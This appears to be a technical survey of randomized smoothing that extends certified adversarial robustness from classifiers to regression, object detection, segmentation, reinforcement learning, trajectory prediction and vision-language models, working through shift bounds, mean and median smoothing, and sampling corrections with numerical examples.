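# Randomized smoothing beyond classification: certified regression, detection, segmentation, reinforcement learning and generative models

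## From a certified label to other kinds of output

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and combines the results into a single answer. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, where it guarantees that such changes leave the label the same. Many models output something else, such as a steering angle, boxes around the pedestrians in a street scene, or a paragraph of text. The mathematics used for classifiers also applies to these outputs once they are rephrased as yes/no questions.

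Such a malicious change is usually called an adversarial perturbation. An attacker alters the input so slightly that a person notices no difference, but the model's output goes badly wrong. The best-known attacks target classifiers, but *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) lists others that make speech recognizers output any phrase the attacker chooses or make image reconstruction miss tumors in MRI scans. Many defenses that seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks. These failures motivate certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation up to a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage.

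Size here means the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. All inputs within distance ε of x form the l2 ball of radius ε around x, and ε is the input radius of the certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. A typical input photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so these are small changes to the whole image.

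### The guarantee for a classifier

The base model f is the original network, which the method treats as a black box. The smoothed model g returns the label that f outputs most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. Every certificate applies to g, and smoothing does not make f itself more robust, so anyone who wants the protection has to deploy g instead.

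Let p be the probability that f returns its most common label under the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, g returns the same label at every input less than σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the inputs harder for f to classify, which lowers p and the accuracy of g.

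The guarantee holds because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. An attacker may be able to flip f at a single point, but to flip the vote they must flip it over a large share of the cloud. Among all base models with the same p, the label's probability falls most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, where it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The certified radius is the value of ‖δ‖ at which this equals one half. Since the real base model could be this worst case, p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

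The proof assumes nothing about f, so the method scales to large networks. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly and certifies at that radius. A certificate alone guarantees only that the label stays constant, so the label may still be wrong. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that such certificates are sound but not complete, so an input that fails to get one may still be robust.

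### The shift bound

Nothing in the argument depends on the output being a label. It needs only a statement about the output that is either true or false, which is what "event" means from here on. Let p be the probability that an event holds when the base model sees x plus noise. Then at any input within distance ε of x, the probability of the same event lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

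Kumar and Goldstein give the lower bound for any function with values 0 and 1, and applying it to the opposite event gives the upper bound. Both bounds follow from a more general result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which shows that for any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed value changes by at most the distance the input moves, divided by σ. The bounds therefore apply to graded scores as well as yes/no events.

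Take p = 0.9 and an attacker who may move the input by ε = σ. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. Whatever the attacker does inside the ball, at least 61% of the noisy outputs still satisfy the event. Other starting points give these floors:

| Probability p before the attack | Floor at ε = σ/2 | Floor at ε = σ | Floor at ε = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
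| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Certification depends heavily on concentration, meaning how tightly the base model's outputs cluster when noise is added. An event that holds 99% of the time under noise remains likely even after quite large shifts, but one that holds 60% of the time is nearly useless for certification.

The label certificate is the case where the event is "the output is label c" and the floor on its probability must stay above one half. Other thresholds also work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) considers a filter that flags inputs as unsafe and leaves the decision threshold τ adjustable. With Gaussian noise, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). For p = 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.3 increases the radius from 1.28σ to 1.81σ, but the filter then flags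 inputs on weaker evidence.

### Staying close instead of staying the same

A label can stay exactly the same under attack because labels are discrete, and the label with the most votes can stay the same when the counts change slightly. For numerical outputs, averaging a bounded base model over Gaussian noise gives an analytic function of the input, which cannot be constant on any ball, however small, unless it is constant everywhere. Requiring an identical output would therefore certify only averages that ignore their input. The same limit applies to image outputs, which consist of thousands of numbers.

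The guarantee therefore has two parts, an input radius ε and an output bound. If the input moves by at most ε, the smoothed output moves by no more than the output bound. The right way to measure the output's movement depends on the task. For regions in an image, the distance may be based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Kumar and Goldstein fix the input radius and compute the output bound. For models that predict a single number, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, instead have the user fix a tolerance on the output, and their procedure returns the largest input radius it can certify. Both methods measure movement from the smoothed model's own prediction on the unperturbed input, since the true answer is usually unknown when the model is in use.

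A certificate of this kind can be true but too loose to be useful. For example, a proof that a steering angle changes by at most 90 degrees would not help a driver. The bound on these outputs therefore has to be compared with how much change the task can tolerate.

### Turning outputs into events

What remains for each kind of output is to find events whose probabilities pin it down.

When the output is a number, the natural events to consider are "the output is below t", one for each threshold t. If 99% of the noisy steering angles are below 5 degrees, then at least 91% still are after any perturbation of size ε = σ. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses these events to bound the percentiles of the output, which is the basis of median smoothing. A bounding box is four such numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners.

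Images, sets and embeddings (lists of numbers that encode what an input contains) have no natural order, so "below t" makes no sense for them, but the distance between two of them can be measured. Kumar and Goldstein therefore use the event "the output lies in the ball of radius R around z". To guarantee that the ball still holds more than half of the outputs after the input shifts by ε = σ, it must hold more than Φ(1), or about 84%, of them before the shift. Two balls that each hold more than half of the outputs must share a point, and center smoothing bases its guarantee on this.

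Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, consider the event "pixel i has label c" separately for each pixel. Treating the entire label map as a single class would make every one-pixel change a new class, so no map would win a clear majority. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same reduction to maps that show which pixels drove a classifier's decision, treating each map as a segmentation and certifying it pixel by pixel.

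In reinforcement learning, a policy picks actions step by step and collects reward over an episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the event "the total reward exceeds t". An attack may then change single actions as long as the total stays above t, which suits a game like Pong, where moves matter far more when the ball is near the paddle. The plain shift bound does not apply because it assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation without knowing the noise. In an episode, the attacker sees how the policy reacts to earlier noise and adapts, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues therefore needed a new proof of the bound for this setting.

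Text is the hardest output to reduce to a certified label. If every possible answer is its own class, the number of classes is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length, and noisy runs will hardly ever agree word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu et al., 2025) instead adds a judge, typically another language model, and certifies the event that the judge classifies the answer as harmless. The method adds noise to the image in the prompt and leaves the text unchanged. The certificate covers only the verdict, so the wording may vary, and the calculation has to account for the judge's mistakes.

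Zhang and Frank object that reducing an output to an event of the form "inside or outside this region" discards information about how steeply the function changes near the input. By also measuring the gradient of the smoothed model, they obtained clearly larger radii on a small task, predicting the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. For most outputs, though, the certificate is based only on the event probabilities.

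### Samples, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by running n noisy copies of the input through the base model and counting how often the event occurs. It then converts the count into a lower confidence limit, usually with the Clopper–Pearson formula for success rates, and uses this limit in place of p in the certificate. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 samples to guess the top label and then 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability, because reusing the first batch would favor whichever label happened to do well in it. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image.

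The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all n outputs agree, the lower confidence limit on their probability is only α^(1/n), where α is the failure probability. For α = 0.001, the radius is at most 1.50σ with 100 samples, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

The failure probability α is the chance that a certificate is wrong because the samples were unlucky. It does not measure whether the prediction is correct, and it does not depend on the attacker's skill. It applies to one statement at a time, so the chance that at least one of N statements is false can be as high as Nα. With α = 0.001 and a thousand pixels, that bound is 1, which leaves no guarantee that all the certificates hold at once. Fischer and colleagues therefore need a statistical correction for the many tests they run on a single image.

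Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that takes much less computation. Their α limits the average share of future inputs that are certified even though an attack has flipped the prediction, but there is no guarantee for any particular input. The certification step needs one run of the model, compared with 1,950 for ordinary smoothing. In their ImageNet test, at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, their method certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

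When the lower limit for a label does not clear one half, the procedure abstains (declines to answer), either because the noisy outputs are split or because the sample is too small to reveal the majority. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000, so most of the abstentions at 100 samples were due to the small sample. A certified label also does not guarantee that the procedure will answer on a perturbed input. A perturbation just inside the true robust radius can push the vote so close to one half that the sampled procedure abstains most of the time, even though the label of g is unchanged. This matters where a refusal is itself harmful, as it may be in a vehicle.

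### Why a denoiser often comes first

Ordinary networks are trained on clean photographs, so they do badly under the heavy noise that useful values of σ add. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the classifier unchanged and placed a network that removes Gaussian noise in front of it. An off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Adding the denoiser raised this to 31% without access to the classifier's internals and 33% with access. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison.

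The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together form a new base model, and the certificate covers the combination. The denoiser only has to remove random noise, a problem engineers had worked on for decades. Finding and removing the adversarial perturbation would be a hopeless task, but the certificate does not require it.

Better denoisers closed the gap. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and certified 71% accuracy at radius 0.5 without retraining anything. But Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoised image drifts further from the original as σ grows, which can mislead the classifier. They trained the classifier on especially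 damaging errors of this kind and report 74% at radius 0.5, against 68% for a version fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, a difference of six images in a test of 100.

Chiang and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an object detector for the same reason. In classification, the noisy predictions must agree often enough for the vote to clear a threshold, and further agreement only increases the certified radius. For a box coordinate, the width of the output bound depends on how widely the noisy predictions scatter, so any scatter the denoiser removes can tighten the certificate.

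## Averaging a bounded output

The simplest way to smooth a numerical output is to average it. Mean smoothing replaces the base model f with

g(x) = E[f(x + noise)],

the average of f's outputs over the Gaussian noise. If every output of f lies between two known limits l and u, a small perturbation can move g only so far. The resulting guarantee is easy to prove, but for most numerical predictions it is too loose to use.

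### A bound from the mean and the range

The rescaled output (f − l)/(u − l) lies between 0 and 1, so the shift bound for graded scores applies to its average. Undoing the rescaling shows that at every input within distance ε of x, the smoothed output lies between

l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), where p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l).

Here p is the position of the mean within the range, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top.

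Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the lower bound by comparing f with a two-valued model that outputs u on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation and l on the other. The boundary is placed so that the two models have the same mean at x. The perturbation shifts the noise toward the l side. Since f stays between l and u, it cannot exceed the two-valued model on the u side or fall below it on the l side. The shift therefore moves weight from where f is lower than the two-valued model to where f is higher, so f's mean cannot fall further than the two-valued model's. The base model could itself be this two-valued model, so no better bound can be derived from the mean and range alone.

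*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks whose architecture limits how fast their output can change with the input. It describes smoothing as imposing such a limit by averaging.

For a horizontal coordinate of a bounding box in an image 416 pixels wide, l = 0 and u = 416. Chiang and colleagues certify their object detector at ε = 0.36 with σ = 0.25, so ε/σ = 1.44. If the noisy predictions average 208, then p = 0.5, and the bound guarantees that the smoothed coordinate stays between about 31 and 385. If they average 400, it stays between about 262 and 416.

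### Why the bound is loose for regression

The two results differ only because of where the mean lies. The interval is 354 pixels wide in the middle of the image and 154 near the edge. Chiang and colleagues point out that boxes near the image border therefore get tighter certificates than boxes near the center, regardless of how reliable the detector is there. A detector that predicts a coordinate of 208 for every noisy copy gets the same interval as one that alternates between 0 and 416.

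Outliers cause a different problem, because they can move the average. Suppose 95% of the noisy predictions are 100 and the other 5% are 416. Their mean is about 116. At ε/σ = 1.44, an attack can raise the share of outliers from 5% to about 42%, which moves the mean to about 232. The median would stay at 100, because 58% of the predictions are still 100, and this is why Chiang and colleagues use it. Averaging can also produce an answer that the base model never gives. If half of the noisy copies yield one box and half another, the average is a box between the two that may contain neither object.

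When the output has no upper limit, the mean gives no finite upper bound. A base model that outputs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 1, which a perturbation of size σ can raise to about 18. If the model instead outputs a million with probability one in a million, the mean is still 1, but the same perturbation can raise it to about 87. With rarer and larger outliers, the perturbed mean can grow without limit while the original mean stays at 1. Clipping the outputs to a chosen range restores a bound, but the certificate then applies to the average of the clipped outputs, and a wide range makes the bound loose.

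The range also affects the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the mean, subtracting (u − l)√(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the sample average, where n is the number of samples and α the failure probability. For the box coordinate with α = 0.001, this correction is 17 pixels with 2,000 samples and 2.4 pixels with 100,000. More samples remove most of this error but leave the 354-pixel interval almost unchanged.

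### Using the whole distribution

The noisy outputs contain much more information than their average. Let p(s) be the probability that the noisy output is at least s. The average of any output between l and u equals l plus the area under p(s) from l to u. "The output is at least s" is a yes/no event, so the shift bound applies at each threshold s separately. Adding up the results gives the lower bound

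g(x′) ≥ l + ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(s)) − ε/σ) ds, integrated from l to u,

for every x′ within distance ε of x. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the upper bound.

With exact probabilities, this bound is never worse than the range-based bound. The floor Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) is convex in p, so the average of the floors is at least the floor of the average, which is what the range-based bound uses. The two bounds are equal when every noisy output is either l or u.

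A computer can check only finitely many thresholds, so Kumar and colleagues replace the integral with a sum. For thresholds s₁ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, with s₀ = l, the lower bound is

l + Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(sⱼ)) − ε/σ).

The worst-case base model now descends from u to l in steps, with one step at each threshold.

For the box coordinate, suppose 98% of the noisy predictions lie between 200 and 216, with 1% below and 1% above. Then p(200) = 0.99 and p(216) = 0.01. After a perturbation with ε/σ = 1.44, the probability that a prediction is at least 200 is still at least 0.81, which contributes 200 × 0.81 ≈ 162 to the lower bound. The threshold at 216 adds almost nothing. By symmetry, the upper bound is about 254. The interval shrinks from 354 pixels to 91, although the mean may be 208 in both cases.

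The remaining width comes almost entirely from the 2% of outliers, because the bound must allow for them to lie at 0 or 416 and for an attack to make them much more common. With only 0.1% outliers on each side, the interval is 190 to 226.

If the output has no upper limit (u = ∞), the upper bound is infinite, because a finite sample cannot rule out rare, very large outputs. The lower bound does not contain u, so it needs only a lower limit on the output. This helps when only a fall in the average matters, as with the expected return of a policy that collects non-negative rewards.

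### Estimating the distribution from samples

The sum uses many probabilities, and the certificate is valid only if the bounds on all of them hold at once. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a band around the entire observed distribution function. With probability at least 1 − α, the true probability differs from the share observed in n samples by at most √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) at all thresholds at once. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, that is 0.0062. Adding thresholds does not widen the band, so the user can space them as finely as they like.

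The band has the same width everywhere, which is a disadvantage near 0 and 1, where small differences in probability matter most. If all 100,000 outputs exceed some threshold, the band guarantees a probability of only 0.9938. The Clopper–Pearson limit for a single event would be 0.99993. The effect on the box coordinate is clear, with α = 0.001 in the sampled rows:

| Information about the noisy outputs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
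|---|---|---|
| Exact mean of 208, nothing else | 31 | 385 |
| 98% between 200 and 216, exact probabilities | 162 | 254 |
| The same shares observed in 100,000 samples | 152 | 264 |
| The same shares observed in 2,000 samples | 114 | 302 |

Kumar and colleagues developed the method for classifiers' confidence scores, which usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the classes. Ordinary smoothing counts only the top class for each noisy copy of the input, so a top score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. Kumar and colleagues instead average the scores and certify the radius within which the average stays above a chosen cutoff. The lower bound on the average falls as the radius grows, so a binary search can find this radius.

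Their example of what the mean misses is a classifier that gives the top class a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. If the true distribution of scores were known, the certified radius for keeping the average above one half would be infinite. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the band reduces this radius to about 1.17σ. The range-based bound gives only 0.11σ for the same sample, because it must also hold for a classifier that scores 1 on slightly more than half of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest.

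The experiments used the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. At σ = 0.25, a label's certified radius had very little to do with the network's confidence in it. Many ImageNet images had low confidence scores but radii close to the maximum of about 0.95 that the sample size allowed, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of confidence would often be wrong.

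Kumar and colleagues compared the two bounds at several cutoffs, with σ at 0.25 and 0.50. The distribution-based bound gave clearly higher certified accuracy, for instance at radius 0.25. Part of this gap could have come from the statistical correction to the mean, so on CIFAR-10 they also ran the range-based method with the uncorrected sample average, the most favorable value it could have. Its certified accuracy still mostly stayed below that of the distribution-based method. Requiring the top class to have a positive margin over the runner-up certified slightly more images than requiring an average score above one half.

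These certificates guarantee that an attack cannot push the average score below the cutoff, but they do not guarantee that the score is calibrated. If a network's predictions with a score of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, that score can still be certified.

### Averages of vectors

Averages of images, embeddings and other vectors also obey a bound. Certifying every coordinate separately and combining the results is wasteful, because d coordinates that may each move by b allow a total l2 movement of b√d. A better bound comes from looking only at the direction in which the average moves. Along that direction each output is a single number, and these numbers span at most D, the largest distance between any two outputs. Taking the worst position of the mean gives

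‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ D (2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1).

Under this bound, the smoothed output can move by up to 38% of D at ε = σ and 68% at ε = 2σ. For small perturbations, the bound is approximately 0.40Dε/σ. If every output has norm at most B, then D is at most 2B.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, although D can depend on it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) notes that the obvious extension of the one-dimensional proof introduces a factor that grows with the dimension, the expected length of a Gaussian vector. The paper proves a bound without this factor. Few-shot classifiers learn a class from a handful of examples and can choose a label by comparing embeddings. The certified radius is the distance from the smoothed embedding to the nearest decision boundary, divided by the maximum rate at which the embedding can move as the input changes. For embeddings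 of length at most 1 and σ = 0.25, that rate is about 3.2, so an embedding 0.2 from the boundary has a certified radius of about 0.06.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the shift bound to a score between 0 and 1 instead of bounding the whole feature vector. Its feature vectors have length 1, so it can convert the result into a bound on their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. The range-based bound works better here than for box coordinates because similar vectors have cosines near the top of the range. At ε = σ, an average cosine of 0.9 cannot fall below about 0.48, while an average of 0 could fall to −0.68.

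*Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies averaging to the bounded part of a network whose overall output is unbounded. The network reconstructs an MRI scan by alternating between a denoiser and a step that fits the image to the scanner's measurements. The fitted image grows with the measurements, so the range-based bound does not apply to the whole network. SMUG instead averages the denoiser's output at every round. Assuming only that this output has bounded length, the paper proves that the final image moves by at most a constant times the perturbation.

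That constant stays bounded over many rounds only if σ is large compared with the length of the denoised images. For 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, the length can reach 100, and the theorem then requires σ to be about 80, which is far too much noise for any denoiser. The practical evidence for the method therefore comes from tests against attacks, where it did better than averaging the whole network. Liang and colleagues also warn that averaging images blurs fine structure, and they obtained sharper reconstructions by learning how to weight each noisy copy.

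Kumar and Goldstein compare the bound for averaged vectors with center smoothing, which returns the center of a small ball of outputs instead of their average. They tested networks that compress or reconstruct images, with ε = 2σ. For d pixel values between 0 and 1, D is at most √d, so the average can move by at most 0.68√d. This bound is 19.04 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. The center smoothing certificates were smaller at every input radius tested.

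The comparison favors center smoothing because its certificate uses the noisy outputs around each image, while the bound for averages is the same for every image. Kumar and Goldstein also state the general bound using the sum of the largest and smallest output lengths instead of D. This sum is too small for vectors that can point in opposite directions, but the two figures above are correct.

Averages can also have a local certificate. The distance from g(x′) to g(x) is at most the average distance from the noisy outputs at x′ to g(x). The distribution-based bound applies to this average distance because it is a single number. If 99% of the noisy MNIST reconstructions at x lie within distance 1 of g(x), and none can be further away than 28, then at ε = 2σ the average reconstruction can move by at most about 11 instead of 19. If the share is 99.9%, it can move by at most about 4.7.

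## Taking the median or another percentile

Percentiles avoid the mean's sensitivity to outliers. The p-th percentile of the noisy outputs is the value that a fraction p of them fall at or below, and it does not change when the outputs above it increase. Chiang and colleagues proposed percentile smoothing, which returns this value instead of the mean. Setting p = 0.5 gives median smoothing, the usual choice for regression.

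### Two versions of a percentile

Let F(y) be the probability that the base model's output is at most y when it sees x plus noise. If F rises steadily, exactly one y has F(y) = p. Many models have discrete outputs, though, and then F moves in jumps. If half of the noisy outputs are 100 and the other half are 200, F equals 0.5 all the way from 100 up to 200, and any number in that stretch could pass as the median. Chiang and colleagues therefore define two versions:

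- the lower version is the supremum of all y with F(y) ≤ p;
- the upper version is the infimum of all y with F(y) ≥ p.

In the example the lower version, 200, is larger than the upper version, 100, because the versions are named for the bounds in which they appear. A lower bound is more informative when it is higher, and an upper bound is more informative when it is lower. The two versions are equal when F has no flat stretch at height p.

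### The central lemma

Define two shifted percentages,

p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Let L be the lower version of the p₋-th percentile at the clean input x, and U the upper version of the p₊-th percentile at x. By the lemma, the p-th percentile at x + δ lies between L and U for every perturbation δ shorter than ε.

The proof applies the shift bound to one event on each side. For the upper side:

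1. By the definition of U, the event "the output is at most U" has probability at least p₊ at x.
2. The shift bound says that moving the input by less than ε leaves this event with a probability above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ε/σ).
3. Since Φ⁻¹(p₊) = Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ, the two shifts cancel, and the probability at x + δ is above p.
4. More than a share p of the noisy outputs at x + δ are therefore at most U, so their p-th percentile cannot exceed U.

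For the lower bound, take any number y below L. The event "the output is at most y" has probability at most p₋ at x, so its probability at x + δ is below p. The p-th percentile at x + δ is therefore at least y. This holds for every y below L, so the percentile is at least L.

The proof does not use the limits l and u that the bound for averages needs, and it holds for either version of the percentile at x + δ.

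For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, so the object detector's ratio of ε/σ = 1.44 gives p₋ = Φ(−1.44) ≈ 0.075 and p₊ = Φ(1.44) ≈ 0.925. The median output at any input inside the ball therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs at the clean input.

Percentiles other than the median have lopsided bounds. At the same ratio, the 90th percentile lies between the 44th and the 99.7th. Its upper bound depends on the largest 0.3% of the outputs, which are hard to estimate from a sample. A low percentile can still be the right choice when only low values are harmful, as with a policy's total reward.

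### Tight and scattered outputs

The horizontal box coordinate from the previous section, in an image 416 pixels wide, shows how much the answer depends on the outputs. All rows use ε/σ = 1.44 and exact probabilities. The last column uses only the mean and the range.

| Noisy outputs at the clean input | The median stays between | The mean stays between |
|---|---|---|
| Normal around 208, standard deviation 5 | 201 and 215 | 31 and 385 |
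| Normal around 208, standard deviation 40 | 150 and 266 | 31 and 385 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 416 | 31 and 385 | 31 and 385 |
| 95% at 208, 5% at 416 | 208 and 208 | 35 and 388 |
| 92% at 208, 8% at 416 | 208 and 416 | 38 and 390 |

The width of the certified interval depends only on the gap between the two percentiles, so a detector whose outputs vary little under noise gets a tight interval anywhere in the image. If the outputs are spread evenly over the whole range, the median gives no tighter an interval than the mean.

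The share of outliers differs by three percentage points between the last two rows. Outliers on one side don't affect the bound, however extreme they are, until their share exceeds 7.5%. Just above that share, the bound jumps to the outliers' values. A base model that switches between two answers can therefore get a useless certificate even if its output is steady most of the time.

As an example of unbounded outputs, Chiang and colleagues consider noisy outputs that follow a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). The range is infinite, so the range-based bound gives no finite limit on the mean. The p₊-th percentile of this distribution is Φ⁻¹(p₊) = ε/σ, so the median stays within ±ε/σ of zero, or ±1.44 here. The mean would have the same bound if the exact distribution were known, but a finite sample cannot establish that bound.

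If the base model's noisy outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the median can move by at most sε/σ. A linear base model reaches this limit when the input moves by ε in the steepest direction. Improving the lemma's bound therefore requires knowing more about the base model than the distribution of its noisy outputs.

### Which sampled outputs to use

In practice, the percentiles must be estimated from a sample. Sorting the n sampled outputs gives the order statistics K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. The bound uses the smallest q for which K_q ≥ U with probability at least 1 − α.

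K_q falls below U only if at least q of the outputs do. Each output falls below U with probability at most p₊, independently of the others, so the chance that at most q − 1 of them do is at least the corresponding binomial probability:

P(K_q ≥ U) ≥ Σ C(n, i) p₊ⁱ (1 − p₊)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs out of n. A binary search finds the smallest q that brings the sum to 1 − α. For the median, the lower position is n + 1 − q by symmetry.

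Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples and a confidence level of 99.999%, which allows a failure probability of at most 0.00001. At ε/σ = 1.44, the formula gives the 1,899th smallest output as the upper bound and the 102nd as the lower bound. The 1,899th fails with probability 0.0000074, while the 1,898th would slightly exceed the limit, at 0.0000113. If the limit applies to the chance that either bound fails, the positions move out to the 1,900th and the 101st.

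Because the sample is finite, these outputs sit near its 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 7.5th and 92.5th. For N(0, 1) outputs, this widens the interval from ±1.44 to about ±1.64.

The largest of n sampled outputs falls below U with probability up to p₊ⁿ, so if n is too small, no sampled output can serve as the upper bound at the required confidence. At this ratio, 99.999% confidence takes at least 148 samples. With fewer, the upper bound must be a known limit of the output, or infinity. With 2,000 samples and the same confidence, the method can handle ratios ε/σ up to about 2.5.

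The lemma covers the exact median, but a deployed system reports the median of a sample. With 2,000 samples and the same confidence, the error on each side is within about five percentage points, so the reported value is at most the 55th percentile of the true distribution. To make the guarantee cover the reported value, a user can apply the lemma to the 55th percentile instead of the 50th, which raises the upper percentage from 92.5 to about 94.

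### An answer the base model could have given

When the base model outputs a single number, the median is always a value that the model produces, or a limit of such values. Chiang and colleagues consider this useful for discrete outputs and labels, where an average of 2 and 3 has no meaning. Their algorithm sorts the n sampled outputs and returns the one at position 0.5n, so its estimate is also a value that the model produced. Software that averages the two middle outputs when n is even would not guarantee this.

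When a model outputs several numbers, each median is a value the model produced for that coordinate, but the medians together may form an output it never produced. For example, if (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) are the equally likely outputs, the medians give (1, 1). *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes the certificate as a hyperrectangle, a box with one guaranteed interval for each coordinate.

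### What more noise gains and costs

Raising σ moves both percentiles toward the median. With ε = 0.36, σ = 0.5 gives the 24th and 76th percentiles, and σ = 1 gives the 36th and 64th. But more noise also scatters the outputs more. For a linear base model, the scatter s grows in proportion to σ, so the bound sε/σ does not change. More noise tightens the certificate only when the scatter grows more slowly than σ, and it usually makes the prediction less accurate.

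In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on models that predict a pedestrian's next twelve positions from the past nine. The input radius was 0.1 meters over all the past positions together, and σ ranged from 0.08 to 0.4. A Wiener filter, a classical method for cleaning signals, removed some of the noise before each prediction.

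For EqMotion, the paper's main model, a σ that gives an average error of 1.2 meters in the final predicted position yields an output bound of 0.78 meters. Raising σ until the average error is 1.4 meters reduces the bound to 0.57 meters. Without the filter, the two bounds are 1.20 and 0.80 meters, so adding the filter reduces the bound slightly more than adding the extra noise does.

Pedestrian positions have no natural limits, so Bahari and colleagues could bound the mean only by clipping every coordinate to the range of the model's predictions on the training data. The median needed no clipping, and its bounds were still considerably smaller.

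It is less clear whether such bounds help a vehicle. Smoothing raised EqMotion's average final error only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.14 meters, but the farthest point the certificate allows was on average 2.07 meters from the true position. In 57% of the test scenes, another pedestrian was inside the certified region, so the certificate could not rule out a collision. The prediction itself collided with another pedestrian in 10.6% of scenes.

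The algorithm also takes its percentiles directly from 100 samples, without correcting for sampling error. At σ = 0.08 the exact percentiles are roughly the 11th and the 89th, but 99.9% confidence in each bound would require the 2nd and the 99th of the 100 sorted outputs, so corrected intervals would be wider than the published ones.

Some models propose 20 possible paths, and their published bound of 0.51 meters applies to the path closest to the true path. Nobody knows which one that is when the prediction is made, so the bound describes a benchmark score, and a vehicle on the road cannot rely on it as a guarantee.

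### Certified image-quality scores

Blind image-quality metrics are neural networks that rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with an undistorted original. Video services use them for quality control, and public benchmarks use them to rank image-processing software. A developer can cheat such a benchmark by adding an invisible perturbation that raises the score without improving the picture. Median smoothing applies directly to these metrics because a metric's output is a single number.

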